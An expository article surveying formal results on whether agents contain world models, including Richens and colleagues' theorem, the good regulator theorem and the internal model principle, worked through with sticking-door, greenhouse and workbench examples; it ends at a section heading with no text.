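# Which agents contain world models: formal results and the search for a general definition

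## What it means to ask whether an agent contains a world model

A world model is, roughly, something inside an agent that carries information about how the agent's surroundings work. In computer science, an agent is broadly anything that takes in information and picks actions, such as a robot vacuum cleaner or a rat in a maze. Some artificial agents contain a world model because an engineer put one there. In many others, nobody designed one, and whether one has formed anyway is an open question. The answer matters somewhat in practice because if people could extract the model from a capable agent, they could inspect it and use it to predict the results of the agent's plans.

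*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) made the question more precise by proving that any agent competent enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The answer then depends heavily on what counts as an agent, as competence and as a model. "Model" is the most troublesome of these terms. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) finds "world model" still loosely defined, with uses ranging from learned simulators to systems that generate future observations and actions together.

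### Agents, environments and a sticking door

The formal setting is a loop between an agent and its environment, which is the system the agent acts on. The agent receives information about the environment's state and acts, the state changes in response, and the agent receives new information. The transition function, usually written P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ given the present state s and the agent's action a.

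Suppose a robot faces a door that sticks and has a spring. The door has two states, closed and open, and the robot has two actions, push and wait.

| Present state | Action | Chance the door is open next | Chance it is closed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed | push | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| closed | wait | 0 | 1 |
| open | push | 1 | 0 |
| open | wait | 0 | 1 |

This table is the whole transition function. The states, the actions and the transition function together form a controlled Markov process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The process includes no reward, so nothing yet makes an open door better than a closed one. Richens and colleagues also assume that the process is finite, that its probabilities stay fixed over time, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The door meets the last condition because it has a spring, without which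 it would stay open forever after one successful push.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or a probability for each action, from what it has seen so far. "Always push" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin". In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) calls a policy deterministic if it chooses one action for each history, and Markovian if it depends only on the latest state. Earlier history can matter even to a robot that sees the door perfectly. Zhu points out that past transitions help to identify an unfamiliar environment. For example, a robot new to this door could count how many of its pushes worked.

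A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal as an additional input, so one agent can pursue many goals. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals the agent must meet in order. For example, "open the door, let it close, then open it again on the next push" has depth three. A goal's width is the number of alternative sequences that would each satisfy it.

These theorems measure an agent's competence by its failure rate, δ, which is the largest fraction by which its chance of reaching a goal falls short of the best possible chance. Suppose the robot's goal is to have the closed door open after one step. Its best option is to push, which succeeds with probability 0.7. A robot that pushes has a shortfall of zero on this goal, even though it fails three times in ten. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between pushing and waiting succeeds with probability 0.35, half the best possible, so its failure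 rate is at least 0.5.

If the lights are off, the robot's observations may no longer reveal the door's true state. This is called partial observability. An observer who knew the transition function and the robot's history could still calculate the probability that the door is open. After one push on a closed door, that probability is 0.7; after a second push, it is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91. If the robot then waits, the door is certainly closed. These probabilities are belief states. Observations can also update a belief state. If a sensor clicks 90% of the time when the door is open and 20% when it is closed, a click after the first push raises the probability that the door is open from 0.7 to 0.63/0.69, or about 0.91. Some work uses a coarser kind of belief state, the set of states that remain possible.

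The name "belief state" is a little misleading, because it describes what an observer could infer from the history. The robot itself may not contain any such number.

### Three things that go by the same name

People use "world model" for at least three things, and an agent can have one without the others.

A state representation is an internal record of how things are now. For example, the robot might have a memory cell that holds 1 when the door is open and 0 when it is closed. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) define a world model along these lines. In their example, a neural network steers a robot vacuum cleaner around a living room. They reduce the room to the robot's position on a floor plan, and the network contains a model if some simple function recovers that position from its internal activity. They add further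 conditions to rule out trivial cases. They deliberately leave the effects of actions to later work, so a robot could meet a definition of this kind without containing the number 0.7.

A predictive model describes what actions lead to. Richens and colleagues define a world model as any approximation of the transition function whose error stays within some bound ε for every state, action and next state. One-step predictions are enough because they can be combined to predict longer sequences. For example, the four rows of the door's table can be used to calculate the probability of any sequence of events under any policy.

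A consulted model is a part of the agent that it uses to predict the results of candidate actions, which it compares before choosing one. Engineers build such models deliberately in model-based reinforcement learning, and Li and colleagues remark that it is clear where the model is in those systems.

These can differ widely. An engineer who knows all four rows of the door's table could work out the best action for every goal on a very long list, at every point in every history up to some length, and give the robot only the answers. The robot would look up what to do, and no part of it would predict anything. Yet if the goals are varied enough, someone could work backwards from the answers to a good estimate of 0.7, so the predictive information is present. Conversely, a robot that consults a model in which the door opens one time in ten has a consulted model but a bad predictive one.

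Li and colleagues use the example of a lookup table to object to behavioural tests in general. A program could predict every next board position in tic-tac-toe from a stored list of move sequences, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. Their objection is partly about how to use the word "model", but they also want to know whether good performance will carry over to situations outside the test, and a finite list gives no reason to expect that.

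The recent theorems mostly concern predictive models. Richens and colleagues distinguish these from representations of the state alone, and they say explicitly that their proof shows the policy encodes a model but doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan. "Contain", in their title, means that someone could recover the transition function by querying the policy with enough different goals. This is a result about the information in the policy, and it establishes less than most people picture when they hear that an agent has a model of the world in its head.

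### Brooks against the inner model

The idea of a model in the head owes much to the psychologist Kenneth Craik. His book *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) proposed that thought translates outside events into symbols, derives further symbols from them, and then translates back. An organism that carries a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. This is a consulted model, and it is useful because testing something in the model takes fewer resources than testing it in reality, as when an engineer tests a bridge in thought without sending a train over it.

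Craik's example of a model was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea. *Reasoning about possibilities* contrasts Craik's models, which share the input-output relations of what they simulate, with those of the later psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, which have a structure that corresponds, as far as possible, to the situation itself. This somewhat understates what Craik required. He asked for a "similar relation-structure", a working mechanism that operates in the same way as the original in the respects that matter. The tide predictor meets this requirement because it combines oscillations as the tide does, while a printed tide table would hardly qualify, even though it would give the same outputs.

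The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the other side. In the 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation", Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, because a robot can sense what it needs when it needs it, and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from the interaction between sensing and acting. Jordanous (2020), in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, quotes Brooks's view that representation is "the wrong unit of abstraction" for most of an intelligent system. In a later paper, which Jordanous also quotes, Brooks denied having rejected representation altogether and allowed for "representations which are partial models of the world". Brooks did rule out the traditional representation schemes of AI and explicit representations of goals.

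The ban on explicit goals matters. A robot in Brooks's style that pushes whatever its bumper touches will get the sticking door open sooner or later. It doesn't need to know how often the door sticks, and the same rule would be just as good if a push worked only one time in five. Brooks is right about that one task. But if the robot can be given many different goals, it may face a choice between making at least eight of the next ten pushes on the closed door succeed and making fewer than eight succeed. The better choice then depends on how often a push works. The theorem of Richens and colleagues applies to agents that succeed across goals of this sort, so it doesn't cover Brooks's single-purpose machines. It counts against the more ambitious claim that agents can become fully general without learning a model. The philosopher Andy Clark guessed at a similar boundary in 1999, in a passage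 that Jordanous quotes. He expected inner models to become more evident as tasks concern the distant, the abstract and the non-existent.

### What a full answer would need

The question in its present form comes from Santiago Cifuentes, who became a fellow in November 2025 at Dovetail Research, a group that works on the mathematical theory of agents. On the web forum LessWrong, Cifuentes described a project to extend earlier results that "aim to characterize which agents contain world models", such as those in the paper by Richens and colleagues, and to find a more general definition of a world model.

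In mathematics, characterizing the agents that contain world models means finding a condition that all of these agents meet and no other agent meets. This requires proving both that any agent that meets the condition has a model and that any agent with a model meets the condition.

Most of the known results argue in only one direction, from an agent's competence to its having a world model. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces this argument from the good regulator theorem of 1970, which concerns devices that keep a system steady, through recent theorems about agents that cope with altered environments, to the work of Richens and colleagues. In the paper's own setting, unlike the earlier ones, the agent gets no label for its task or surroundings. It gets only its own stream of experience, so any information it has about the world must be stored in its memory.

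Competence is a sufficient sign of a model but not a necessary one. If the robot had the exact table for the door but a bug in its planning code made it always wait, it would have a perfect predictive model and still be useless at opening doors. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may learn a model and still fall short of their standard because of planning errors, in which case their procedure may underestimate what the agent has learned.

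*World Models in Pieces* (2026) has a result about agents that fail the competence test. If an agent does not meet the competence bound in the real environment, one can construct different dynamics under which the same policy does meet it, so behaviour alone no longer identifies the true transition function. This does not fill the gap, because it limits what an outsider can infer from the policy and leaves open what is inside the agent. For example, the buggy robot still has the correct table in its memory, even though its behaviour is consistent with any door.

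Under a broad definition of "model", almost anything contains one, so it is easy to prove that competent agents do and hopeless to prove that only competent agents do. A strict definition makes the first proof harder and the second easier. Zhu's definition, a learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics in support of understanding, prediction or decision-making, is broad. It suits an introduction to a varied field, but a theorem needs a stricter one.

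*World model*, a short note in Dovetail's wiki, discusses how much tighter the requirement should be. Alex Altair, who writes the wiki, asks readers in *About this wiki* to take its statements about agents as opinion. According to the note, the purpose of a model is to let the agent predict the outcomes of actions it could take. An agent typically couldn't hold a perfect copy of its world, so requiring an isomorphism, an exact match between model and world, would be too strict. A homomorphism is looser. It may merge states, for instance by ignoring the colour of the door, provided that it preserves how the remaining states change. Altair considers even this usually too strict. In the door example, a robot whose model has 0.65 in place of 0.7 fails the requirement, although its model would serve for nearly any purpose.

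Altair therefore expects a useful definition to include some allowance for error. This could be a single number, like the ε of Richens and colleagues, or a partial ordering, in which some models are better than others and some pairs have no ranking. Suppose one robot has the right figure for pushing but is wrong about the spring, and the reverse is true of another. Which robot has the better model depends on what the model will be used for.

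## Regulators that must be models: the good regulator theorem and the internal model principle

The earliest theorems meant to show that competence requires a model are about regulators, which are devices that keep something steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat does. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that a successful regulator must model what it regulates. An engineer could then start on a model without worrying that the work might be wasted. Brain scientists could use the result too, since Conant and Ashby regarded the brain as a regulator for its owner's survival. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, counts more than 1,700 citations of the paper and adds that people still dispute whether it shows what its title claims.

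### A greenhouse that stays at 20 degrees

The theorem needs three sets: the system's states S, the regulator's responses R, and the outcomes Z. A fixed rule ψ gives the outcome for each pair of state and response. For example, if a controller regulates a greenhouse, the state is the weather and the outcome is the temperature inside.

| Weather | Heater on | Do nothing | Open the vents |
|---|---|---|---|
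| cold | 20° | 10° | 5° |
| mild | 30° | 20° | 20° |
| hot | 40° | 30° | 20° |

This table is ψ. The weather has some fixed probability distribution, and a regulator is a set of probabilities p(R | S) of giving each response R in each state S.

Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z). Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero when the same outcome always occurs. Conant and Ashby considered other measures of success, such as staying within a set of good outcomes, but entropy also works when outcomes have no numerical scale, as with the species of fish caught in a trawl.

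Now suppose that 40% of days are cold, and that on cold days the controller tosses a coin to choose between heating and doing nothing. On other days it keeps the greenhouse at 20°. The greenhouse is then at 20° on 80% of days and at 10° on the other 20%, so the entropy is about 0.72 bits. If the controller heats more often on cold days, the split becomes more uneven and the entropy falls, reaching zero when it heats on every cold day.

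The proof generalises this step. Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes. Moving a little probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one always lowers the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. All the responses an optimal regulator gives to one state must therefore lead to the same outcome.

On mild days, doing nothing and opening the vents both give 20°. A controller that chooses between these two at random is still optimal, but it could always choose the same one without changing any outcome. Once it does this for every state, its response is a function h of the state, and Conant and Ashby call it a simplest optimal regulator. They consider it a model because its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping".

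### How little the mapping may contain

Conant and Ashby's title refers to "every good regulator", but they concede that some optimal regulators are not models in their sense, namely "unnecessarily complex" ones like the controller that tosses a coin on mild days. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) criticize the title for the same reason, then prove their own theorem using a different notion of model.

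The word "model" is a bigger problem. According to the paper's abstract, the regulator will be isomorphic to the system, but the proof establishes only a function from the system's states to the regulator's responses, and this function may map different states to the same response. If the greenhouse controller opens the vents on both mild and hot days, nobody can tell from the open vents whether the day is mild or hot.

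A function can even give the same output for every input. Suppose the greenhouse also has a furnace that heats it to 45° in any weather. A controller that always runs the furnace is optimal, because its outcome entropy is zero, and it counts as a model, because its response is a function of the weather. But the response never changes, so observing it gives no information about the weather. An optimal controller can also kill the plants, as this one would, because low entropy makes a result regular but not necessarily desirable.

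In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) calls the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper perhaps the most misleading Wentworth had seen on any piece of mathematics. One objection, opposite to the furnace example, is that a regulator that merely copies its input to its output would count as a model of an arbitrarily complex system. Conant and Ashby's discussion allows the regulator to get information by various routes, but their proof describes it by p(R | S), which lets it see the state directly and leaves it nothing to work out.

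Wentworth first has the regulator work from some data X, such as instrument readings, that are enough to determine the state. The theorem still holds, in that a simplest optimal regulator's response depends only on the state, even though the regulator has no direct access to it. When X doesn't fully determine the state, Wentworth replaces low entropy with high expected utility as the goal, and the response then depends only on the posterior P(S | X), the probability distribution over states given the data. Wentworth was unsure whether this would also work for entropy. Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, later proved a version for entropy with imperfect knowledge that also allows the outcome to be partly random.

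These changes still concern only behaviour. They show that a simplest optimal regulator acts as if it had worked out the state, or the posterior, and then discarded the data, but a stored list of readings and responses would act the same way.

### Making the regulator store a posterior

Wentworth adds a delay to get a model inside the regulator. The regulator receives some data and must decide what to keep before it learns which task it faces.

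Suppose the greenhouse controller observes the sky and wind in the evening and can leave itself a short note. At midnight, when it can no longer check those observations, it learns which crop is in the greenhouse and decides whether to run the heater. Heating a hardy crop is worth the fuel if the chance of frost is above 60%, and heating a tender crop is worth it if the chance is above 25%.

| Evening | Chance of frost | Heat the hardy crop? | Heat the tender crop? |
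|---|---|---|---|
| cloudy, windy | 10% | no | no |
| cloudy, still | 40% | no | yes |
| clear, windy | 40% | no | yes |
| clear, still | 80% | yes | yes |

If the crop were always the hardy one, the note could be a single yes or no. Since either crop may turn up, the controller needs three different notes, for a 10%, 40% and 80% chance of frost. The two middle evenings can share a note because they call for the same decisions whatever the crop. The shortest adequate note therefore differs between two evenings exactly when the posterior chance of frost differs.

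In Wentworth's notation, X is the first round of data, M is what the regulator stores, and Y is the later information that selects a task, or "game". The proof has two halves:

- If two values of X give the same posterior, the best plan for every game is the same. Storing different things for them would waste space, so a regulator that stores as little as possible stores the same M.
- If two values of X give different posteriors, the set of games must be rich enough that at least one of them has a different best response under the two posteriors. A regulator that stored the same M for both would get that game wrong for one of them, so it must store different values.

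Together these make M isomorphic to the posterior. The notes can use any three marks, so "40%" need not appear anywhere in the controller, and an outsider would need a key to read the marks.

The repair assumes that the regulator plays every game optimally and stores as little as possible, that information arrives in at least two rounds, and that the games are rich enough to separate every pair of posteriors that can arise. The last condition is demanding. If the chance of frost were 40% on one evening and 41% on another, some crop would need a threshold between the two.

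Minimal storage is also a strong assumption. A controller with plenty of memory could choose just as well by storing a photograph of the evening sky and a recording of the wind. These contain enough information to calculate the posterior, but also much more. Like the original theorem, the full result therefore covers only economical regulators. But the second half of the proof, which doesn't assume minimal storage, shows that any regulator that plays a rich enough set of games optimally must store at least enough to tell the posteriors apart. The theorem of Richens and colleagues is similar in that it also relies mainly on a wide range of goals.

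What S represents determines what kind of world model M is. In the greenhouse example, S is tonight's weather, so M is a belief about a state. If S also included a fixed fact about the environment, such as how often a door sticks, M would have to hold a posterior over that too. The proof works in both cases, but by itself it doesn't cover how one state leads to the next.

### Cancelling a disturbance that repeats

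The internal model principle is a family of results from control theory about systems that change over time. Informally, a good controller contains a model of whatever generates the signals it has to follow or cancel. Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham proved an early version for linear systems in 1976. Wonham (1976) applied the idea to abstract automata in *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle* and developed it further with Hepburn.

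A familiar case is the integrator, a component of many industrial controllers that keeps a running total of past errors. When the error reaches zero, the total stops changing and the controller keeps applying the same correction. An integrator can therefore cancel a constant disturbance, and it is in effect a model of a constant signal.

A changing disturbance requires more of the controller. Suppose a machine shakes a workbench in a four-beat cycle of a push up, a pause, a push down and a pause, written as +1, 0, −1, 0. A controller can push back, but it senses only the error, which is the net push on the bench.

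One simple regulator applies a correction k times the size of the error, in the opposite direction. The error is the disturbance divided by 1 + k, so k = 9 leaves a tenth of the disturbance. Raising k shrinks the error but never removes it.

A better design keeps a list of four numbers, all initially zero. On each beat, the controller pushes with the number at the front of the list, subtracts the resulting error from it, and moves the result to the back. On the first beat, it pushes with 0, senses an error of +1, and puts −1 at the back. After four beats, the list is −1, 0, 1, 0, and the bench stops moving.

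From then on the error is zero, so the controller receives no information from outside. It must still produce the right push on every beat. The core of the internal model principle is that it can do this only if its internal cycle matches the machine's.

The controller and the machine match in their dynamics. If the machine starts to push half as hard, the controller measures the error and corrects its list within one cycle. But if the machine switches to a cycle of five beats, a list of four numbers never settles. The designer therefore had to know the length of the cycle in advance, but not the sizes of the pushes, which the controller could find from the error.

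Conant and Ashby thought regulation by error was inferior. In their example, a cow's brain makes its muscles and liver generate more heat when its blood cools. Because the blood must cool first, some variation always remains. The cow also senses cold air at its skin and reacts before its blood cools, which they considered a better method. They were right that regulation by error always leaves some variation when disturbances are unpredictable. But the machine's shaking is predictable after the first cycle, so a controller that works from errors can eventually eliminate them.

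### Wonham's theorem

Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, states the result using only sets and functions. Let α be the rule that takes the whole system, including the controller, from one state to the next, and let γ be the operation of reading off the controller's part of that state. The theorem has four conditions:

- **Internal stability.** From any starting state, the whole system settles into a set of states that follow the outside world's own dynamics.
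- **Perfect regulation.** In these settled states the error is zero.
- **Error feedback.** While the error is zero, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.
- **Detectability.** Someone who watched the controller's states for long enough could work out which settled state the whole system began in.

Wonham concludes that the controller has its own next-state rule, α_C, with α_C(γ(x)) = γ(α(x)) whenever the error is zero. In the workbench example, letting everything run for one step and then reading the list gives the same answer as reading the list first and then advancing it alone. Wonham also shows that no two settled states share a controller state, so the controller's copy of the outside world is complete.

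To prove this last claim, suppose two different settled states shared a controller state. Because the controller runs on its own, it would go through the same sequence of states forever in both cases. Nobody could then tell the two settled states apart by watching the controller, which contradicts detectability.

Detectability depends partly on how we describe the environment. If the machine's power is off but its wheel keeps turning, the controller can't distinguish the wheel's four positions. They must be merged into one state before the theorem applies, so the resulting model has a single state that never changes. In *The Internal Model Principle*, Harwood (2025) acknowledges that merging can make the match trivial in some systems, though not in all. When a reader objected that the theorem seemed to assume its conclusion, Harwood replied that this sounded about right. In Harwood's view,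 Wonham adds the claim that real controllers meet the theorem's conditions when they are doing their job.

Error feedback looks like the most convenient of the four, but Wonham derives it in a second version. If regulation must remain perfect when the parameters of the environment, the controller and the thing it controls all vary widely enough, then the controller must use error feedback and contain an internal model.

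### A model as a map that preserves change

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, separate the definition of a model from the assumptions about control. For systems that run without input, M is a model of X if there is a map μ from the states of X to the states of M with two properties. It is surjective, meaning that every state of M corresponds to at least one state of X. It also commutes with the dynamics:

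μ(next state of x) = next state of μ(x)

This is a homomorphism in the sense of Altair's note, so M may merge states of X. Baltieri and colleagues extend the definition to systems with inputs, connect it to belief updating, and then rebuild the internal model principle from four assumptions.

| Assumption | In the workbench example |
|---|---|
| 1. There is an environment that runs on its own, a plant that the environment and the controller both affect, and a controller that senses the plant. | the machine, the bench and the list |
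| 2. From any start, the whole system eventually reaches the target states and stays there. | the bench stops moving for good |
| 3. After that, the controller runs without input. | the controller just cycles through its list |
| 4. Each environment state that still occurs goes with exactly one state of the whole system. | each beat of the machine goes with one arrangement of the list |

The first three assumptions imply that the controller models the whole settled system, including the plant and the controller itself. The fourth is needed to conclude that the controller models the environment, which is what Hepburn and Wonham meant by the internal model principle.

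Baltieri and colleagues consider the third assumption strong. If there is noise and the target is a range instead of an exact value, a controller has to keep reacting to stay within the range, so it never runs without input. They consider the fourth even stronger and hard to justify in practice.

A small change to the workbench controller shows why. If it keeps its four numbers in fixed slots and moves a pointer from one slot to the next, it cancels the shaking exactly as before. But the slot where the −1 ends up now depends on where the pointer started. Each beat of the machine can therefore occur with four different controller states, so the fourth assumption fails. It seems odd that only the first controller should count as a model of the machine, when both contain the same cycle and make the same pushes.

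Without the fourth assumption, the result is very easy to prove. Ignoring everything except the controller gives a map from the whole system to the controller. The third assumption makes the controller run on its own, so this map commutes with the dynamics. By the same argument, any part that runs on its own is a model of any system that contains it.

Baltieri and colleagues call the extreme case a trivial model. The system consists of two parts that don't affect each other, so its state is a pair (m, f) and each component changes by its own rule. Suppose a room contains a clock and a swinging pendulum. The map from the room's state to the clock's state is surjective and commutes with the dynamics, so the clock is a model of the room, even though it carries no information about the pendulum. Baltieri and colleagues accept such cases as a normal feature of a good definition, much as zero is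 a number. But this means that the claim that a system contains a model may be empty unless one also shows that the two parts are coupled.

They also point out that μ is part of an engineer's description of both systems from outside, not a mechanism inside the controller.

### Two clocks and a radioactive rock

Even a model that carries information about its environment may not be connected to it. Harwood (2025), in *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle*, imagines one clock in Aberystwyth and another in Brighton, both showing the right time, so that you can read either one to know exactly what the other shows. Unlike the clock and the pendulum, these two started in step and have stayed that way. But if someone smashes the clock in Brighton, the clock in Aberystwyth keeps running as before.

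Wonham's 2018 conditions require the system to settle from any starting state. This would exclude the clocks, because clocks that start an hour apart stay an hour apart. Harwood worked mainly from the 1976 version, which assumes only that the system stays within its good states.

Thobani (2024) gives a stranger example in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, which Harwood retells. High and low waves alternate on a shore, one each hour. The first wave throws a radioactive rock high up the beach if the wave is high, or drags it to the seabed if the wave is low. No later wave moves the rock. Its radioactivity decays predictably, so it indicates how many hours have passed, and its position indicates which kind of wave came first. Together these determine the present wave. The rock changes without further input from the waves, and each of its states corresponds to a state of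 the sea, so by the principle's standard it models the waves, although it controls nothing.

Read strictly, the requirement that the system settle from any starting state would also exclude the rock, because a rock that began out of reach and out of step would stay out of step. But Thobani's objection is more general, because any controller with something like a clock in it can match a great many regular environments if one groups the states suitably. Thobani proposes that a model must make predictions that represent variables in the target system, in a form the agent can use to guide its behaviour. The rock fails this test, but the workbench controller seems to pass, because the number at the front of its list amounts to a prediction of the next push and the controller acts on it.

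Harwood raises two more objections that matter for agents in general. The first is that the controller models the environment only in the good states, whereas an agent that has to get out of a bad state needs to know about bad states too. The second is that the theory is deterministic. If the machine skipped beats at random, a controller that ran on its own would soon lose sync with it. Harwood notes that Wonham's controllers contain the dynamics but can't respond to anything unexpected, while Conant and Ashby's regulators respond to random events but contain nothing about how one event leads to another.

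Neither result requires the agent to know what its actions do. In the internal model principle, the environment takes no input, so the machine shakes the bench in the same way whatever the controller does. The bench responds to the controller, but the model covers only the settled states. The controller makes just one push in each of those states, so the model contains no information about what a different push would have done. The transition function of the sticking door, by contrast, has a row for every action in every state, including actions a sensible robot would never choose.

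## Recovering the environment from an agent's choices

Unlike the regulator theorems, the theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns what an agent's different actions would do. Its proof works somewhat like offering someone a series of bets. Suppose a skilled gambler can bet either that a coin will land heads more than 60 times in 100 or that it won't, and prefers the first bet. The coin must then favour heads, and an observer can find out by how much by changing the number 60 until the gambler's preference flips. Richens and colleagues vary an agent's goals in the same way to estimate the probability of every transition in its environment.

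### The assumptions and the error bound

The environment is a finite controlled Markov process of the kind already described, with every state reachable from every other. It must also offer at least two actions, since otherwise the agent has nothing to choose between. The agent sees the state in full, and its policy is deterministic. (Agents that act at random or see only part of the state need a further proof.)

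Richens and colleagues write goals in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. A basic goal combines a set of acceptable states and actions with a time, which can be "now", "next" (on the following step) or "eventually" (at any point from now on, however distant). Longer goals put these in sequence. For example, one successful trial of the sticking door is

⟨eventually: door closed and robot pushes; next: door open⟩

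The robot can take as long as it likes to reach the closed door, but once it pushes, that trial counts. If the sequence calls for an open door and the door stays closed, the robot fails the whole sequence and can't try again.

The word "or" joins alternative sequences into a single goal. In an example from the paper, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. Finding the engineer is the better plan if the repair is difficult, so a good choice depends on how likely each plan is to succeed.

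The theorem applies to any agent that satisfies

P(agent reaches the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible policy reaches it)

for every goal of depth up to n. Nothing else about the agent matters, including how someone built or trained it. If n is greater than 1, the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

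The estimate therefore improves as the agent handles deeper goals or fails less often. When δ is small and n is large, Richens and colleagues get a faster rate, with an error of order δ/√n + 1/n.

### Finding the point where the robot switches

Suppose damp has swollen the sticking door, so that a push now opens it only 30% of the time. An observer doesn't know this figure but can give the robot goals. The door starts open, and the observer gives the robot this goal for some number k:

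- push first, and then have the door open on at most k of the next 10 pushes on the closed door; or
- wait first, and then have it open on more than k of them.

The robot's first action commits it to one of the two alternatives. This action isn't one of the 10 trials, because the door starts open. Whichever alternative it chooses, the robot then lets the spring close the door, pushes, and repeats until it has pushed the closed door 10 times. It can't influence how many pushes work, so only the first decision matters.

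The number of successes follows a binomial distribution, which gives these chances:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | wait |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | wait |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | wait |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | push |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | push |

A perfect robot waits for k = 0, 1 and 2 and pushes from k = 3 onwards. The observer divides the switching point, 3, by the number of trials, 10, and gets 0.3. This matches the true probability exactly only by luck, because the robot would switch at the same place for any true probability between about 0.26 and 0.355. More trials would narrow this range.

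An imperfect robot can switch only slightly too early or too late. If δ = 0.5, the robot may choose the worse alternative only when its chance of success is at least half that of the better one. At k = 2 the two chances are 0.38 and 0.62, so the robot may push even though waiting is better. At k = 3 it may wait even though pushing is better. But at k = 1 and k = 4 the worse alternative has less than a fifth of the better one's chance, so the robot has to choose correctly. It must therefore switch at 2, 3 or 4, and the observer's estimate will be between 0.2 and 0.4.

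The general proof follows the same steps. Let X be the number of successes in T trials, p the true probability of success, and k* the first k at which the agent chooses "at most k". The agent's choices at k* and just before it imply that P(X ≤ k*) and P(X ≥ k*) are both at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). For a perfect agent this lower bound is one half, so k* is the median number of successes; for other agents, k* is near the median. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from an average, shows that k* is within √[Tp(1 − p)/(1 − δ)] of the expected number of successes, Tp. Dividing this distance by T bounds the error in the estimate of p.

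Each trial adds two sub-goals and the first action adds one, so a goal with T trials has depth 2T + 1. With ten trials, the depth is 21 and the bound is 0.145 if δ = 0 and 0.205 if δ = 0.5. The errors in the door example are well below both values.

The proof also shows why every state must be reachable. If the door could get stuck open forever, the robot might never get its next trial, and its chance of success would depend on more than the one probability in question. In a finite environment where every state is reachable, some policy always gets the robot back for another trial eventually.

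To recover the whole transition function, the observer repeats the procedure for each combination of state, action and next state. A binary search, which halves the range of possible switching points with each question, reduces the number of questions to at most four per transition for 10 trials. The published pseudocode differs slightly from the proof. It starts at k = 1 and subtracts half a trial from k*, so in the example it would return 0.25, and it would assign an impossible transition a probability of 0.05. This difference disappears as the number of trials grows.

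Even an agent that usually fails must encode accurate probabilities if it handles deep enough goals. For example, suppose δ = 0.99, so the robot is only guaranteed 1% of the best possible chance of success. If this guarantee holds for goals with 8,400 trials, the estimate must still, by the bound, be within 0.05 of the true 0.3. With so many trials, unless k is close to the expected number, the wrong alternative is so unlikely to succeed that a robot choosing it would not have even 1% of the best possible chance.

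### Why rare transitions may stay unknown

The bound on the error is smaller for rare transitions than for common ones, but it is larger in proportion to the probability itself. Suppose the swollen door also jams on 1% of pushes, and that waiting frees it. For a perfect robot, the bounds are:

| Trials | Depth | Bound for opening (P = 0.3) | Bound for jamming (P = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.145 | 0.031 |
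| 100 | 201 | 0.046 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| 10,000 | 20,001 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

With 100 trials, the observer can estimate the door's chance of opening to within about 15% of its value, but the error for the chance of jamming can be as large as that chance itself. The chance of no jams stays above one half for up to 68 trials, so up to that point a perfect robot answers every question of this kind exactly as it would if the door never jammed.

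Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with imperfect records or limited depth need only a sparse model of the common transitions and don't have to learn every rare one. Accidents are often rare transitions, so a model extracted from such an agent to check its plans may not include them.

However, the bound limits the error of only one procedure, so a large value doesn't prove that the information is missing from the policy. Suppose the observer asks the robot to choose between a jam on one push and three successful openings in a row, which have a chance of 0.027. A perfect robot chooses the openings. If the observer asks for four openings in a row, the chance falls to 0.0081 and the robot chooses the jam. If the observer knows how often the door opens, these two questions, both with a depth of less than 10, are enough to place the chance of jamming between 0.0081 and 0.027. Any limit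 on depth will still leave some transitions too rare to measure, but perhaps fewer than the table suggests.

### Agents that look only one step ahead

The bound is undefined at n = 1 because it divides by zero. This could have been a weakness of the proof, so Richens and colleagues studied what they call myopic agents, whose goals concern only the state immediately after their first action.

An optimal myopic policy places no limit on any individual transition probability. For example, a perfect myopic robot that wants a closed door open on the next step should push it whether a push works 30% or 90% of the time, as long as waiting is no better. The proof generalises this by considering environments where all the actions available in a state have the same effects. Every choice is then equally good, so any policy is optimal for myopic goals, whatever the shared transition probabilities are.

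The policy gives some information about the environment because it ranks the actions. If a perfect robot pushes the door instead of waiting, pushing must be at least as likely to open it. But the ranking doesn't give the probability itself, such as 0.3, and an agent needs only the ranking to be perfect at one-step goals. Longer goals reveal the probability because they compare repeated attempts at one transition with a threshold that the observer picks.

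### From a good model back to competence

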